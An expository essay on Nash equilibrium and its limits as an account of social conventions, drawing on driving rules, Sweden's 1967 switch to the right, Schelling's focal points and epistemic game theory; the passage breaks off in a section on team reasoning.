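# Nash Equilibrium as a Model of Social Coordination, and Its Limits

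## What a Nash equilibrium says about a population

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what other people do. It is named after the American mathematician John Nash, but the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had already used it in 1838 for firms deciding how much to produce. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the case of two players whose interests are exactly opposed. In his doctoral dissertation, *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) defined the equilibrium for any number of players with any mixture of shared and opposed interests.

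Economists apply Nash equilibrium to auctions, bargaining and arms control. Philosophers and social scientists also use it to explain conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on. In this explanation, people follow a convention because others do, and no law or promise is needed to keep them to it. Much of the explanation's plausibility comes from assumptions that are not part of the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so the definition needs to be stated exactly.

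### One game, three equilibria

A formal game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player from every possible combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values a result, whether or not money is involved. Only comparisons among a single player's payoffs matter. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding ten to each, does not change the equilibria, and Nash concluded that one player's payoffs are effectively incomparable with another's.

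*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a game for two players with two strategies each. Nash attached no story to it, but it fits two drivers approaching each other on a road without rules. Each keeps left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −10. The first number in each cell is the payoff to driver A.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
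|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game: it has several equilibria, and the players do well by fitting their choices to one another's. A player's best response is the choice that pays that player most, given what the others do. Against a driver who keeps left, the best response is to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, let s be the combination, let uᵢ be the payoff to player i, and let (s; tᵢ) be the same combination after player i alone has switched to strategy tᵢ. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

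uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s; tᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ open to that player.

Only one player's strategy differs between the two sides of the inequality. Everyone else stays put.

In the table, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, because either one who switched alone would drop from 1 to −10. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either driver would gain 11 by switching alone. The two equilibria are also strict, which means that a player who switches alone loses, whereas the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires only that the player does not gain.

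Players may also randomise. Suppose B keeps left with probability q. Averaged over many meetings, keeping left pays A

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10,

and keeping right pays A

q × (−10) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 11q.

The two are equal when 22q = 11, so q is one half. If B tosses a coin, A can do no better than toss one too, and the same is true for B if A tosses a coin, so both drivers tossing coins is also an equilibrium. It is a bad one, with an expected payoff of −4.5 for each driver.

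The coin-tossing equilibrium is mixed, and it is not strict. Against a coin-tosser, left, right and any blend of the two all have an expected payoff of −4.5, so a driver who stops tossing the coin loses nothing. No mixed equilibrium is strict, because a player who puts some weight on two strategies must find them equally good, or else would drop the worse one. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar for that year's Nobel prizes, points out that such an equilibrium is potentially unstable because each player has infinitely many other best responses. The drivers' equilibrium is clearly unstable. If the chance of meeting a left-keeper rises from 50% to 51%, the expected payoff is about −4.4 for left and −4.6 for right, so anyone who notices starts keeping left, which raises that chance further.

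Nash proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many strategies, has at least one equilibrium. The proof needs mixed strategies, in which players choose among their strategies at random with set probabilities. In another of his examples, a two-player game, none of the four combinations of pure strategies is an equilibrium because at least one player would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, one player chooses between two strategies with probabilities 9/16 and 7/16, and the other with probabilities 7/17 and 10/17. Since the theorem guarantees that any finite model of a social practice has an equilibrium, what matters is whether the practice people actually follow is one.

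### Reasoners and crowds

The inequality does not explain why anyone's behaviour should satisfy it. Nash offered two reasons in his dissertation and, according to Kuhn and colleagues, nowhere else in his published work.

One interpretation of Nash equilibrium concerns a game that people play once, knowing its full structure and reasoning perfectly. Nash held that a rational prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out for themselves, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the last requirement. At the Nobel seminar, the economist Eric van Damme called a theory that fails it "self-destroying". For example, if a well-known textbook on rational driving told A to keep left and B to keep right, A would expect B to keep right and would do the same.

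The problem is the word "unique", because the drivers have three equilibria. If A follows the left-hand equilibrium and B follows the right-hand one, they collide. Nash called a game solvable only if combining players' strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium, and he marked the game in the table as unsolvable. He allowed that good informal reasons sometimes narrow the choice of equilibrium, and he described this reading as "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The problem is severe for the study of conventions, since a convention is a case where some other arrangement would have served as well.

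His other reading, which he called "mass-action", does not require participants to know the structure of the game or to reason in complex ways. Each position in the game has a whole population of participants, and each round is played by one person drawn at random from every population. Within each population, each strategy is used with a stable average frequency. Participants learn from experience the average payoff of each strategy, and then use only those with the highest. Every strategy in use is therefore a best response to the prevailing frequencies, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

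On this reading, nobody has to randomize, because a mixed equilibrium of one half and one half can describe a population in which half the people always do one thing and the other half always do the other. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, an economist's review of the reasons for expecting equilibrium, illustrated this with a population of traders who meet in pairs to divide gains worth 4. A trader bargains boldly or cautiously. Two cautious traders get 2 each. A bold trader takes 3 from a cautious one, who keeps 1. Two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. If a share x of the traders is bold, a bold trader gets 3(1 − x) on average and a cautious trader gets 2 − x. These are equal when x is one half.

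The even split among traders is stable, unlike the one among drivers. If the bold share rises to 60%, boldness yields 1.2 and caution 1.4, so some bold traders turn cautious. If it falls to 40%, boldness yields 1.8 and caution 1.6, so the bold share rises again. Both splits satisfy the same inequality, so the definition of Nash equilibrium alone cannot distinguish a stable mixture from one that a small disturbance would destroy. The stability of the traders' split also depends on how they meet. If each meeting takes place in one trader's shop, and traders can behave differently as owners and as visitors, the even split becomes unstable even though the payoffs are the same. The population then drifts to one of two strict equilibria, with owners bold and visitors cautious or the other way round.

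The mass-action argument assumes stable frequencies. It shows that a population is in equilibrium once it has settled and learned which strategies work best, but it does not show that a population will settle. Nash added that one can expect only an approximate equilibrium in practice, because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies are all imperfect.

The argument also assumes that people know the payoff of every strategy, including strategies that nobody uses. Jörgen Weibull, another speaker at the Nobel seminar, showed that if people only copy behaviour they see, a population can come to rest in a state that is not an equilibrium. In a market where every trader is cautious, for example, a bold trader would earn 3 instead of 2, but there is no bold trader to copy. Under a broad class of imitation rules, a resting state must be an equilibrium if every strategy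 still has some users, or if the state survives small disturbances, such as a few people trying something new. The second condition is probably more relevant to a long-standing custom, because travellers, children and eccentrics regularly cause small disturbances.

### Four reasons to expect equilibrium, and their gaps

People can respond sensibly to a mistaken expectation. If one driver keeps left, expecting the other to keep left, and the other keeps right, expecting the first to keep right, they crash even though each chose the best response to what they expected. Mailath separated two assumptions that equilibrium analysis combines, that people do what is best for them given their expectations and that those expectations are correct. The second is much harder to justify, and none of the four usual justifications he reviewed works in general.

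If people talk beforehand and reach an agreement that they all believe will hold, it has to be an equilibrium, or somebody would have a reason to break it. This works well for the drivers, because a driver who says "left" wants the other to believe it only if it is true. It works less well in an example that Mailath took from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Members of a team choose high or low effort. A worker who chooses high effort gets 5 if the others also work hard and 0 if they do not. A worker who chooses low effort gets 4 if the others work hard and 3 if they do not. Everyone working hard and everyone slacking are both equilibria. But even a worker who intends to slack gets more if the others work hard, so workers will promise high effort whatever they intend, and the promise carries no information. In other cases people cannot agree. An employer and an applicant may both want a deal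 while one wants a low wage and the other a high one, and their talk is then a bargaining game with several equilibria of its own. And often people have no chance to talk.

The argument from self-fulfilling prediction is closely related to Nash's argument about rational players. If everyone knows a theory that gives a single prediction for the game, that prediction must be an equilibrium. Mailath objects that game theorists lack such a theory. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) instead studied what players would have to know about one another for equilibrium to follow, but Mailath judged that knowing other people's expectations is hardly a weaker assumption than equilibrium itself.

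Sometimes one way of playing is obvious, and the economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Drivers stop at red and go at green because experience has made that the obvious thing to do, although the reverse would also be an equilibrium. But different features of a game can make different choices look obvious. In the team, everyone gets the highest payoff when all work hard, but low effort guarantees at least 3, while high effort can yield nothing. A deeper problem is that standing out doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to choose an option. In an example from the Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory*, two people make separate claims on $100 in whole dollars and get nothing if the claims add up to more. All 101 ways of sharing out the full sum are equilibria. An even split stands out, but to have a reason to claim $50, each person must expect that it stands out for the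 other, who must expect the same in return, and so on.

Mailath thought the last of the four, learning, the least problematic. People who face the same situation repeatedly can find out what others do and what works. They need not understand the game, because they can copy whatever succeeds without knowing why it does. If they correctly learn how others behave and choose what is best, they are in equilibrium. But the conditions are demanding. The situation has to recur, or at least resemble earlier ones. Everyone is also learning at once, so the behaviour each person is trying to learn keeps changing. The standard models assume that people ignore this and treat others' behaviour as fixed, which is more believable in a large population than in a small group, whose members would notice their own influence. Mailath's general result is that if behaviour in a large population converges, it converges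 to an equilibrium. In some games, though, it never converges.

He gave a qualified yes to the question in his title, and came to see equilibrium as the steady state of a community whose members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior". This view fits driving well, since a single commute brings hundreds of repetitions. It gives much weaker support for using equilibrium to predict what strangers will do in a situation they meet once.

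### What the definition leaves open

Even if a practice satisfies the inequality and people have had plenty of time to learn, an equilibrium account of it leaves four questions to settle by other means.

- Which equilibrium the population reaches. The two safe equilibria on the road have identical payoffs. If drivers drift towards whatever pays better, a population that starts with 51% on the left ends up wholly on the left, and one that starts with 49% there ends up wholly on the right, so history decides and the payoff table does not. Sometimes the payoffs do seem to favour one side. Nash mentioned "empirical tests" of a different game with two pure equilibria, in which players tended towards one of them, but he gave no details and his definition treats both alike.
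- By what path. The inequality contains no time and no adjustment rule, that is, no rule for how people change their behaviour in the light of what has happened. When 70% of drivers keep left and 30% keep right, the population is out of equilibrium, and that is all the definition can establish. What the drivers do next depends on whether they compare payoffs, copy their neighbours or wait for an official to decide.
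- How fast. A path that leads to equilibrium may take a week or several centuries, and in the second case an observer will mostly see behaviour that is not in equilibrium. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports a proof that no method of adjusting round by round gets players there efficiently in every complex game.
- What happens if several people move together. Nash built his theory on the absence of coalitions, and the inequality covers only changes that one person makes alone. In the team where everyone slacks, a worker who starts working hard alone falls from 3 to 0, so slacking is an equilibrium, and a strict one. If all of them change at once, each rises from 3 to 5. Game theorists do have a stricter concept, the strong equilibrium, which no group can improve on by moving together, but few games have one. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can therefore be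 very hard for any one person to leave and easy for an organised group.

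## Rules of the road: conventions as equilibria

Two men sit in a boat with an oar each. If only one pulls, the boat turns in a circle. Each pulls because the other does, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in 1739 that they manage this "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Hume called such an arrangement a convention. He thought language, money and respect for other people's property arise in the same way, from a common interest that each person notices in the others and acts on. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, finds two modern ideas in the passage: conventions are equilibria, and people reach them by learning. Hume described the learning when he wrote that the rule about property "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people discover the inconvenience of breaking it.

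### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis restated Hume's idea in the language of game theory in his book *Convention* (1969). His definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces its five clauses. For a country that drives on the left, they come to this:

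1. Everyone keeps left.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep left.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of choices.
4. Provided that at least all but one keep left, everyone prefers that everyone do so.
5. There is another rule, incompatible with the first, about which everyone would feel the same way if at least all but one followed it. Here the other rule is keeping right.

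Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requirement gives drivers grounds for their expectations about each other. A driver keeps left because he expects the others to. The others will do so only if they expect the same of him, so he needs a reason to think that they expect it, and the same need arises again one level higher.

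Clause 5 captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Everybody eats and sleeps, but these regularities are not conventions because they have no workable alternative. Lewis later relaxed the other clauses to allow occasional exceptions, so a rule of the road is still a convention even if a drunk driver sometimes breaks it.

Clause 4 asks for more than a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing their own choice. Clause 4 adds that nobody would gain if some other single person changed theirs. Game theorists call a combination with both properties a coordination equilibrium. In the notation used earlier, it requires

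uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s; tⱼ) for all players i and j and every strategy tⱼ open to player j.

Under Lewis's definition, a practice is a convention only if no one would gain if any one person, themselves included, switched alone. The Nash condition covers only a person's own switch. Driving on the agreed side of the road meets Lewis's condition, since a driver who strays across the road harms the oncoming driver as much as himself. Bargaining between traders does not meet it when owners are bold and visitors cautious. An owner then gets 3 and a visitor 1, and neither gains by switching alone, but the visitor would get 2 if the owner turned cautious. By Lewis's definition, the owners' privilege is not a convention, however long it has lasted.

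### How driving sides spread in Europe

According to *Social Norms* (Young, 2007), drivers keep to the usual side of the road to avoid accidents, so no police are needed to enforce the rule. That motive would support either side, so the payoffs cannot explain why one country keeps left and another right. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) uses the driving sides of Europe to illustrate a theory in which conventions grow out of accumulated precedents. On this theory, communities that rarely meet can settle on different rules by chance, and each rule then persists.

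The early history of driving rules is consistent with treating them as equilibria. Left- and right-hand driving often coexisted within one country, according to Wikipedia's *Left- and right-hand traffic*. In Spain, Barcelona kept right while Madrid kept left until 1 October 1924. Italy let cities with tram networks keep driving on the left if they put up warning signs at their borders. Rome switched to the right on 1 March 1925 and Milan on 3 August 1926, according to the website WorldStandards. Austria switched province by province from 1921.

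Kay (2003), in *Why the world is not on Britain's side*, notes that the French already kept right before the fall of the Bastille, and so rejects the popular account that revolutionaries moved to the right in defiance of the old order. He also rejects the story that knights and samurai kept left to free their sword arms. France's first highway code, of May 1921, made driving on the right the law, but The Connexion's *France’s first highway code introduced 100 years ago in May 1921* (2021) reports that the country nearly chose the left.

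Accumulated precedent explains the patchwork of driving conventions better than it explains how the patchwork ended. Governments made nearly all the changes with known dates. Hitler ordered all of Austria to drive on the right after German troops marched in on 12 March 1938. When Hungary switched, Budapest was allowed to stay on the left for a few more months. Young lists official edicts and the slow merging of local customs among the ways a norm can change, and on the roads most of the change came from edicts. Few countries have switched since, mainly because of the expense. A 1985 estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Would Rather Fight Than Switch* put the possible cost for Britain at $20 billion. About 32% of the world's people live where traffic keeps left, according to Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004).

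### Sweden changes sides

By the 1960s Sweden was the last country on the European mainland to drive on the left. Its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were increasing faster than cross-border traffic. Yet in a 1955 referendum about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided to switch anyway in 1963, and the change took effect on 3 September 1967.

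The drivers' game from the previous section shows why no Swede could have started the switch alone. The first driver to move to the right drops from 1 to −10, and moving is better only when more than half of the others have done it, so even a driver who was convinced that the right was better for the country had every reason to keep left. A tolerable changeover requires far more than half. When a share r of the others keep right, a driver who does the same averages 11r − 10. If staying at home is worth 0, driving on the right is better only when the driver expects more than ten in eleven of the others to have switched. If the driver expects 90% to have switched, staying at home is still better. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but there is one in any game where collisions are worse than staying at home, and the worse the collision, the closer the threshold is to 100%.

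A law requiring people to drive on the right would therefore not have been enough by itself. Every driver had to believe that nearly all the others would switch at the same moment, and that the others believed it too. The government ran a long publicity campaign, whose logo appeared even on milk cartons, and paid most of the cost of the change. Road crews replaced signs and altered traffic signals, engineers rebuilt complicated junctions, and bus companies had to deal with fleets whose doors were all on the left. Pedestrians had to learn to look left first when crossing. During the night of the change, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads. The few vehicles still out had to stop at ten to five in the morning, cross to the other side, and wait there until five. Drivers could see one another switch, which brought the new convention close to common knowledge.

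Over the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average, while the total number of accidents was about normal. This is weak evidence that the right is the safer side, because the government had also temporarily lowered speed limits and tightened the rules on parking, pedestrian crossings and overtaking, and drivers were probably taking unusual care. Within about two years, road deaths had returned to roughly their old level.

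### A crossing and a traffic light

Keeping to one side settles what two drivers do when they meet head on, but at a crossing they must do different things. Suppose two cars arrive together and each driver either goes or waits.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two strict equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other waits. Each favours one of the drivers, and two strangers at an unmarked crossing have no way to tell which of the two they are in. There is also a mixed equilibrium that treats them alike. If B goes with probability p, going pays A

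p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 11p,

and waiting pays 0. The two are equal when p is 1/11. If both drivers go with probability 1/11, neither can do better by changing, and each averages exactly 0, as if neither had ever moved. In 100 of every 121 meetings they both sit and wait, and in one they crash.

A traffic light shows green to one road and red to the other, and each road has green half the time. A driver with a green light knows that the other driver has a red light and will wait, so going has a payoff of 1 and waiting has a payoff of 0. A driver who goes on red gets −10 instead of the 0 from waiting. Neither driver gains by disobeying while the other obeys, and each averages 0.5 when both obey.

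Robert Aumann worked out the general idea in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal guides each player to a strategy, and no player gains by departing from it alone. Write P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the probability that the signal calls for strategy sᵢ from player i and the strategies s₋ᵢ from the others. The condition is that, for every player i, every strategy sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ,

Σ P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

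where the sum runs over everything the others might be doing.

No Nash equilibrium of the crossing game gives the same result as the light, because players in a mixed equilibrium randomise independently. If two drivers each tossed a coin to decide whether to go, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings and get an average payoff of −2.25. With the light, each still goes half the time, but they never go at once. Going on green is still the better choice as long as fewer than one in eleven of the drivers who face a red light ignore it.

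### Priority, ownership and Vanderschraaf's definition

Drivers' positions can serve as a signal without any device. Under the rule of giving way to traffic from the right, which Sweden adopted in the same reform, the driver on the right goes first. Any difference that both drivers can see would also work, even if it has nothing to do with who deserves to go.

Without roles, half the traders in the shop are bold, and each trader averages 1.5 per meeting. If owners are bold and visitors cautious, a trader who spends half the time in each role averages 2. The opposite rule, with bold visitors, would give the same average. Robert Sugden argued in 1986 that conventions of property have this form: whoever already possesses a thing fights for it, and whoever does not gives way. His argument requires that fighting someone who fights back be worse than giving way. The payoffs printed in the Stanford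 Encyclopedia of Philosophy for Sugden's example do not meet this condition, since each of two fighters gets ½ while someone who gives way gets 0, so the person without possession would do better to fight. The traders' payoffs meet it because two bold bargainers get nothing, while a cautious one facing a bold one keeps 1.

Respect for possession seems a model convention, as Hume thought, but Lewis's clause 4 excludes it because a visitor who gives way would much prefer an owner who did not insist. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf both proposed definitions that drop the clause. Vanderschraaf's *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995) defines a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which every agent wants their intended action to be common knowledge. A driver who means to keep left wants everyone to know it, whereas a footballer taking a penalty does not want the goalkeeper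 to know which corner they will aim for. Vanderschraaf argued that many conventions are correlated equilibria but not Nash equilibria.

Whether that is right depends on what counts as the game. If "go on green, wait on red" is itself one of the strategies, then obeying the light is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the light. Vanderschraaf regarded his definition as consistent with Lewis's general viewpoint, and the two do not disagree about why a convention is stable. His version has the advantage of drawing attention to the signal, since nobody could work out from the payoffs at the crossing that green means go, or that the car on the right has priority. He also conceded that neither definition explains how a convention emerges, which Lewis had attributed to chance, agreement, or one option standing out from the rest.

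### Driving by habit

Hodgson and Knudsen (2003), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated how a driving side might emerge. Their model has 40 cars on a two-lane ring of 100 zones, half driving clockwise and half counterclockwise. Before each move, a driver looks ten zones ahead and chooses a lane using a weighted sum of four factors: the side used by cars going the same way, the side used by oncoming cars, whether a car is directly ahead, and the driver's own habit. Habit is a running total of the driver's past positions in which each new move counts for a little less. With a small probability, the driver makes the opposite move by mistake. When two cars collide, both drivers die and are replaced by new ones with randomly drawn dispositions, so dispositions that lead to crashes tend to disappear.

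A convention often formed, on the left in some runs and on the right in others. In one run without errors, however, 18 of the 40 cars settled on the opposite side from the rest and dodged oncoming traffic so well that collisions stopped. With no deaths, no new drivers entered, and the split became permanent.

Hodgson and Knudsen then varied the weights and the error rate over 360 combinations, with 100 runs of each. The weight on habit alone accounted for 62% of the variation in how far the cars converged on one side. Adding the error rate and the other three weights raised this only to 65%. Replacing habit with a short memory of the last few positions helped less. Habit produced a convention only when bad drivers were also weeded out, and it mattered less when the cars could see further ahead. The 62% depends on the range over which they varied each factor, so it applies only to their simulation.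 The mechanism is still plausible, because a driver who sees only a short stretch of road can be misled by a few cars on the wrong side, and habit carries over what the driver learned on earlier stretches.

Real drivers keep old habits when the convention changes. The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving British drivers in France were most concentrated in the first 60 miles from the ferry. Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, experiments suggested that training people early could do more harm than good. A driver who moved to unfamiliar surroundings at the time of the switch made fewer errors than one who stayed home, but made more errors than the other driver after returning.

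### Do people need Lewis's beliefs?

The simulated cars end up with a convention although none of them has any view about what the others expect. Several philosophers think that people are often in the same position, and that Lewis credited them with too much thought. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society with one language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Lewis's definition excludes their language because they know of no alternative, yet the language seems as conventional as any other. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attacked the requirement of common knowledge. Ruth Millikan went furthest, arguing that a convention is a pattern people reproduce largely because there is a precedent for it, such as eating with chopsticks in one place and forks in another, and that unreflective conformity is enough to sustain it.

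Lewis had a partial answer, because he allowed conventions to come in degrees, according to how many people satisfy each clause and how fully. This accounts for the many drivers who have never thought about the matter, but not for Burge's society, in which nobody has the required belief. Burge keeps the requirement that an alternative exist but drops the requirement that people know of it. In his example, it is enough that another language would have served about as well and that the society's members could have learned it with similar effort. This change does not affect the equilibrium part of Lewis's theory. Neither does giving up common knowledge, since a driver needs only to expect that others will keep left to have a reason to do the same.

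Millikan's view is harder to reconcile with the Swedish case, though it describes an ordinary commute well, probably better than Lewis's does. On 2 September 1967, every precedent Swedish drivers knew was for keeping left, yet the next morning they kept right because they expected one another to.

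## Two strangers who must meet without talking

Swedish drivers could change sides together because the government set a time and announced it to everyone. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the idea of a focal point, wanted to know how people coordinate without an announcement. He asked his students to imagine meeting someone in New York City on a given day, with no chance to agree beforehand on where or when. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the American Economic Association adds that many would have waited under the clock.

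Nothing in the payoffs favours Grand Central. Suppose the pair could choose among 100 places and 24 hours. Each of the 2,400 possible meetings is a strict equilibrium, since anyone who alone changes the place or hour misses the other person. Two people who chose at random would meet, on average, once in 2,400 attempts. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how reasoning alone might single out one equilibrium. For two friends who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants, it prescribes a random choice, so they miss each other half the time.

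### Schelling's informal results

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reported how a few dozen people answered problems of the same kind, in which the players could not communicate. The last column gives the chance that players drawn at random from his sample would have succeeded together.

| Problem | Answers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two players name heads or tails and win only if they match | 16 of 22 and 15 of 22 chose heads | 58% |
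| Three players put the letters A, B and C in order and win only if all match | 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 wrote ABC | 55% |
| Two players claim shares of $100 and get nothing if the claims add up to more | 36 of 40 claimed $50 | at least 90% |
| Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 split a $25 tax, and each pays all of it if their offers fall short | 7 of 10 and 5 of 6 chose a split of $10 and $15 | at least 58% |

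Random choice would succeed half the time with the coin and about 3% of the time with the letters. The coin result is weak evidence on its own, because 22 people tossing coins would produce 15 or more heads about one time in fifteen. The letters and $100 results are much harder to explain by chance.

The coin problem also involved a conflict. One player would win $3 if they matched on heads and the other would win $3 if they matched on tails, so if everyone had gone for the $3, nobody would have won anything. Most of the players who would win less on heads chose it anyway.

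Schelling thought a clue has to pick out one option, but the option need not be a good one. In another problem, two commanders want to avoid a clash, and each must draw the line their troops will occupy on a map with several roads and one river. Most people drew it along the river. The fifteen who did not drew fourteen different lines, so only one pair of them agreed. Schelling summed up the argument for such a line as "If not here, where?" Similarly, a couple who lose each other in a department store will go to the information booth if a sign there tells separated customers to do so, whatever they think of the booth.

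The tax problem has the same arithmetic as dividing $25 between two people, but mentioning incomes moved most answers away from an equal split. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to splitting the tax equally. The payoffs were the same throughout, so an account that starts from them leaves out whatever people used to coordinate their answers.

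### What the players would have to know

If a rational player is one who chooses the best response to what they expect, rationality doesn't rule out any meeting place. Ann does best to go to the zoo at four in the morning if she expects Bob to be there. She may expect him because she thinks he expects her, and think that because she thinks he knows what she expects, and so on. Each step is sound, even if both know that the other is rational, but each expectation rests only on another expectation.

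Brandenburger and Aumann worked out what else the players would need to be in equilibrium. They start from the simple case, in which rational players who know one another's choices must be in equilibrium. Mailath found their conditions hardly weaker than equilibrium itself.

Their first theorem covers two players, each with a conjecture that assigns probabilities to what the other will do. If both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. To see why, suppose Bob thinks Ann might go to the library. He knows that she is rational, so the library must be a best response to her conjecture, which he also knows. The same goes for every place where Ann thinks Bob might go. Each conjecture therefore gives probability only to best responses to the other conjecture.

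This theorem does not require common knowledge. Each player has to know these things, but neither has to know that the other knows them. Many game theorists, including Brandenburger and Aumann in their earlier work, had assumed that common knowledge was necessary.

With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players must have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins otherwise. Matt, who has no influence on them, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails with equal probability, independently of each other, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and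 Matt declines it. But Matt may have information that leads him to think a match is 75% likely. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. All three players are rational and each knows the others' conjectures, but the result is not an equilibrium.

The difficulty for two strangers trying to meet in New York is knowing each other's conjectures, and the theorems assume that knowledge. Brandenburger and Aumann call knowledge of what others will do a strong assumption, and they ask how anyone could know what others think. They give the example of a woman buying a car who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, but they put little weight on it. Strangers rarely have comparable information. Even if they did, the theorems would not favour Grand Central, because for any equilibrium, including meeting at the zoo at four in the morning,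 one can construct beliefs that satisfy every condition.

### High or Low

To illustrate their framework, Brandenburger and Aumann use a game with two equilibria, one worth 2 to each player and the other worth 1. In one of the situations they describe, both players are rational, each knows what the other will do, and they end up with 1 each. Their game is a small version of what game theorists call Hi-Lo. With larger stakes it looks like this:

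| | Bob chooses High | Bob chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose High. The puzzle is to say why. If Ann thinks Bob will choose High with probability h, High is worth 10h to her and Low is worth 1 − h, so High is better whenever h is above 1/11. A mild suspicion that Bob will choose High is enough. But best-response reasoning cannot supply even that. Bob, too, should choose High only if he gives at least a 1/11 chance to Ann's choosing it. If each is sure that the other will choose Low, both do best to choose Low, and both turn out to be right. Low and Low is a strict equilibrium, as anyone who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. However long the two think, they get only a conditional conclusion: choose High if the other is likely enough to do so. (There is a mixed equilibrium as well, in which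 each chooses High with probability 1/11. It pays about 0.91 on average, which is worse than settling on Low.)

One could add a principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives everyone the highest payoff. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but it assumes the choice it was meant to explain. It doesn't help in New York, where every meeting place gives the same payoff. A later case covers games in which the better choice is risky.

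### Why standing out is not yet a reason

Lewis relied on salience, his word for the way one option stands out from the others. He thought that however people first settle on an option, precedent makes it more salient, until everyone expects everyone else to conform. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that salience does not give anyone a reason to act. As with the even split of $100, Ann may notice that Grand Central stands out, but she still needs to expect Bob to be there. The philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly asked how it becomes common knowledge that people will choose the salient option.

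In game-theoretic terms, Gilbert's objection is that Nash equilibrium is too weak to explain why people conform to conventions, as Lewis needed it to. If conventions are solutions to coordination games, perfectly rational players who have only the concept of equilibrium to go on have no sufficient reason to follow even a convention they can all see. Principles such as payoff dominance and assumptions about the limits of human reasoning each help in some games, but neither covers every case. The objection applies only to Lewis's explanation of conformity, not to his definition of a convention.

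The economist Michael Bacharach linked this problem to Hi-Lo through the way people describe their options. Suppose that two people win a prize if they pick the same one of four squares, three of them blue and one red. If the options are the individual squares, the game has four equally good equilibria. But people think of the options as "the red one" or "a blue one". If both choose red, they always match. If both pick a blue square at random, they match one time in three, and if one chooses red and the other blue, they never match. With a prize worth 1, the expected payoffs are 1 if both choose red and 1/3 if both choose blue, so choosing between the descriptions is a Hi-Lo game. The New York problem has the same structure if "the obvious place" describes a single location and "somewhere pleasant" describes hundreds. Gilbert's objection then reduces to the question of why anyone should choose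 High.

### Two ways to repair the theory

Bacharach and Sugden proposed that people in such situations reason as a team. Ann gets stuck if she asks, "What should I do, given what Bob will do?" If she and Bob each ask, "What should we do?" instead, they can compare the pair's four possible combinations of choices without forecasting each other's behaviour. Both choosing High is plainly the best combination for the pair, so each chooses High.

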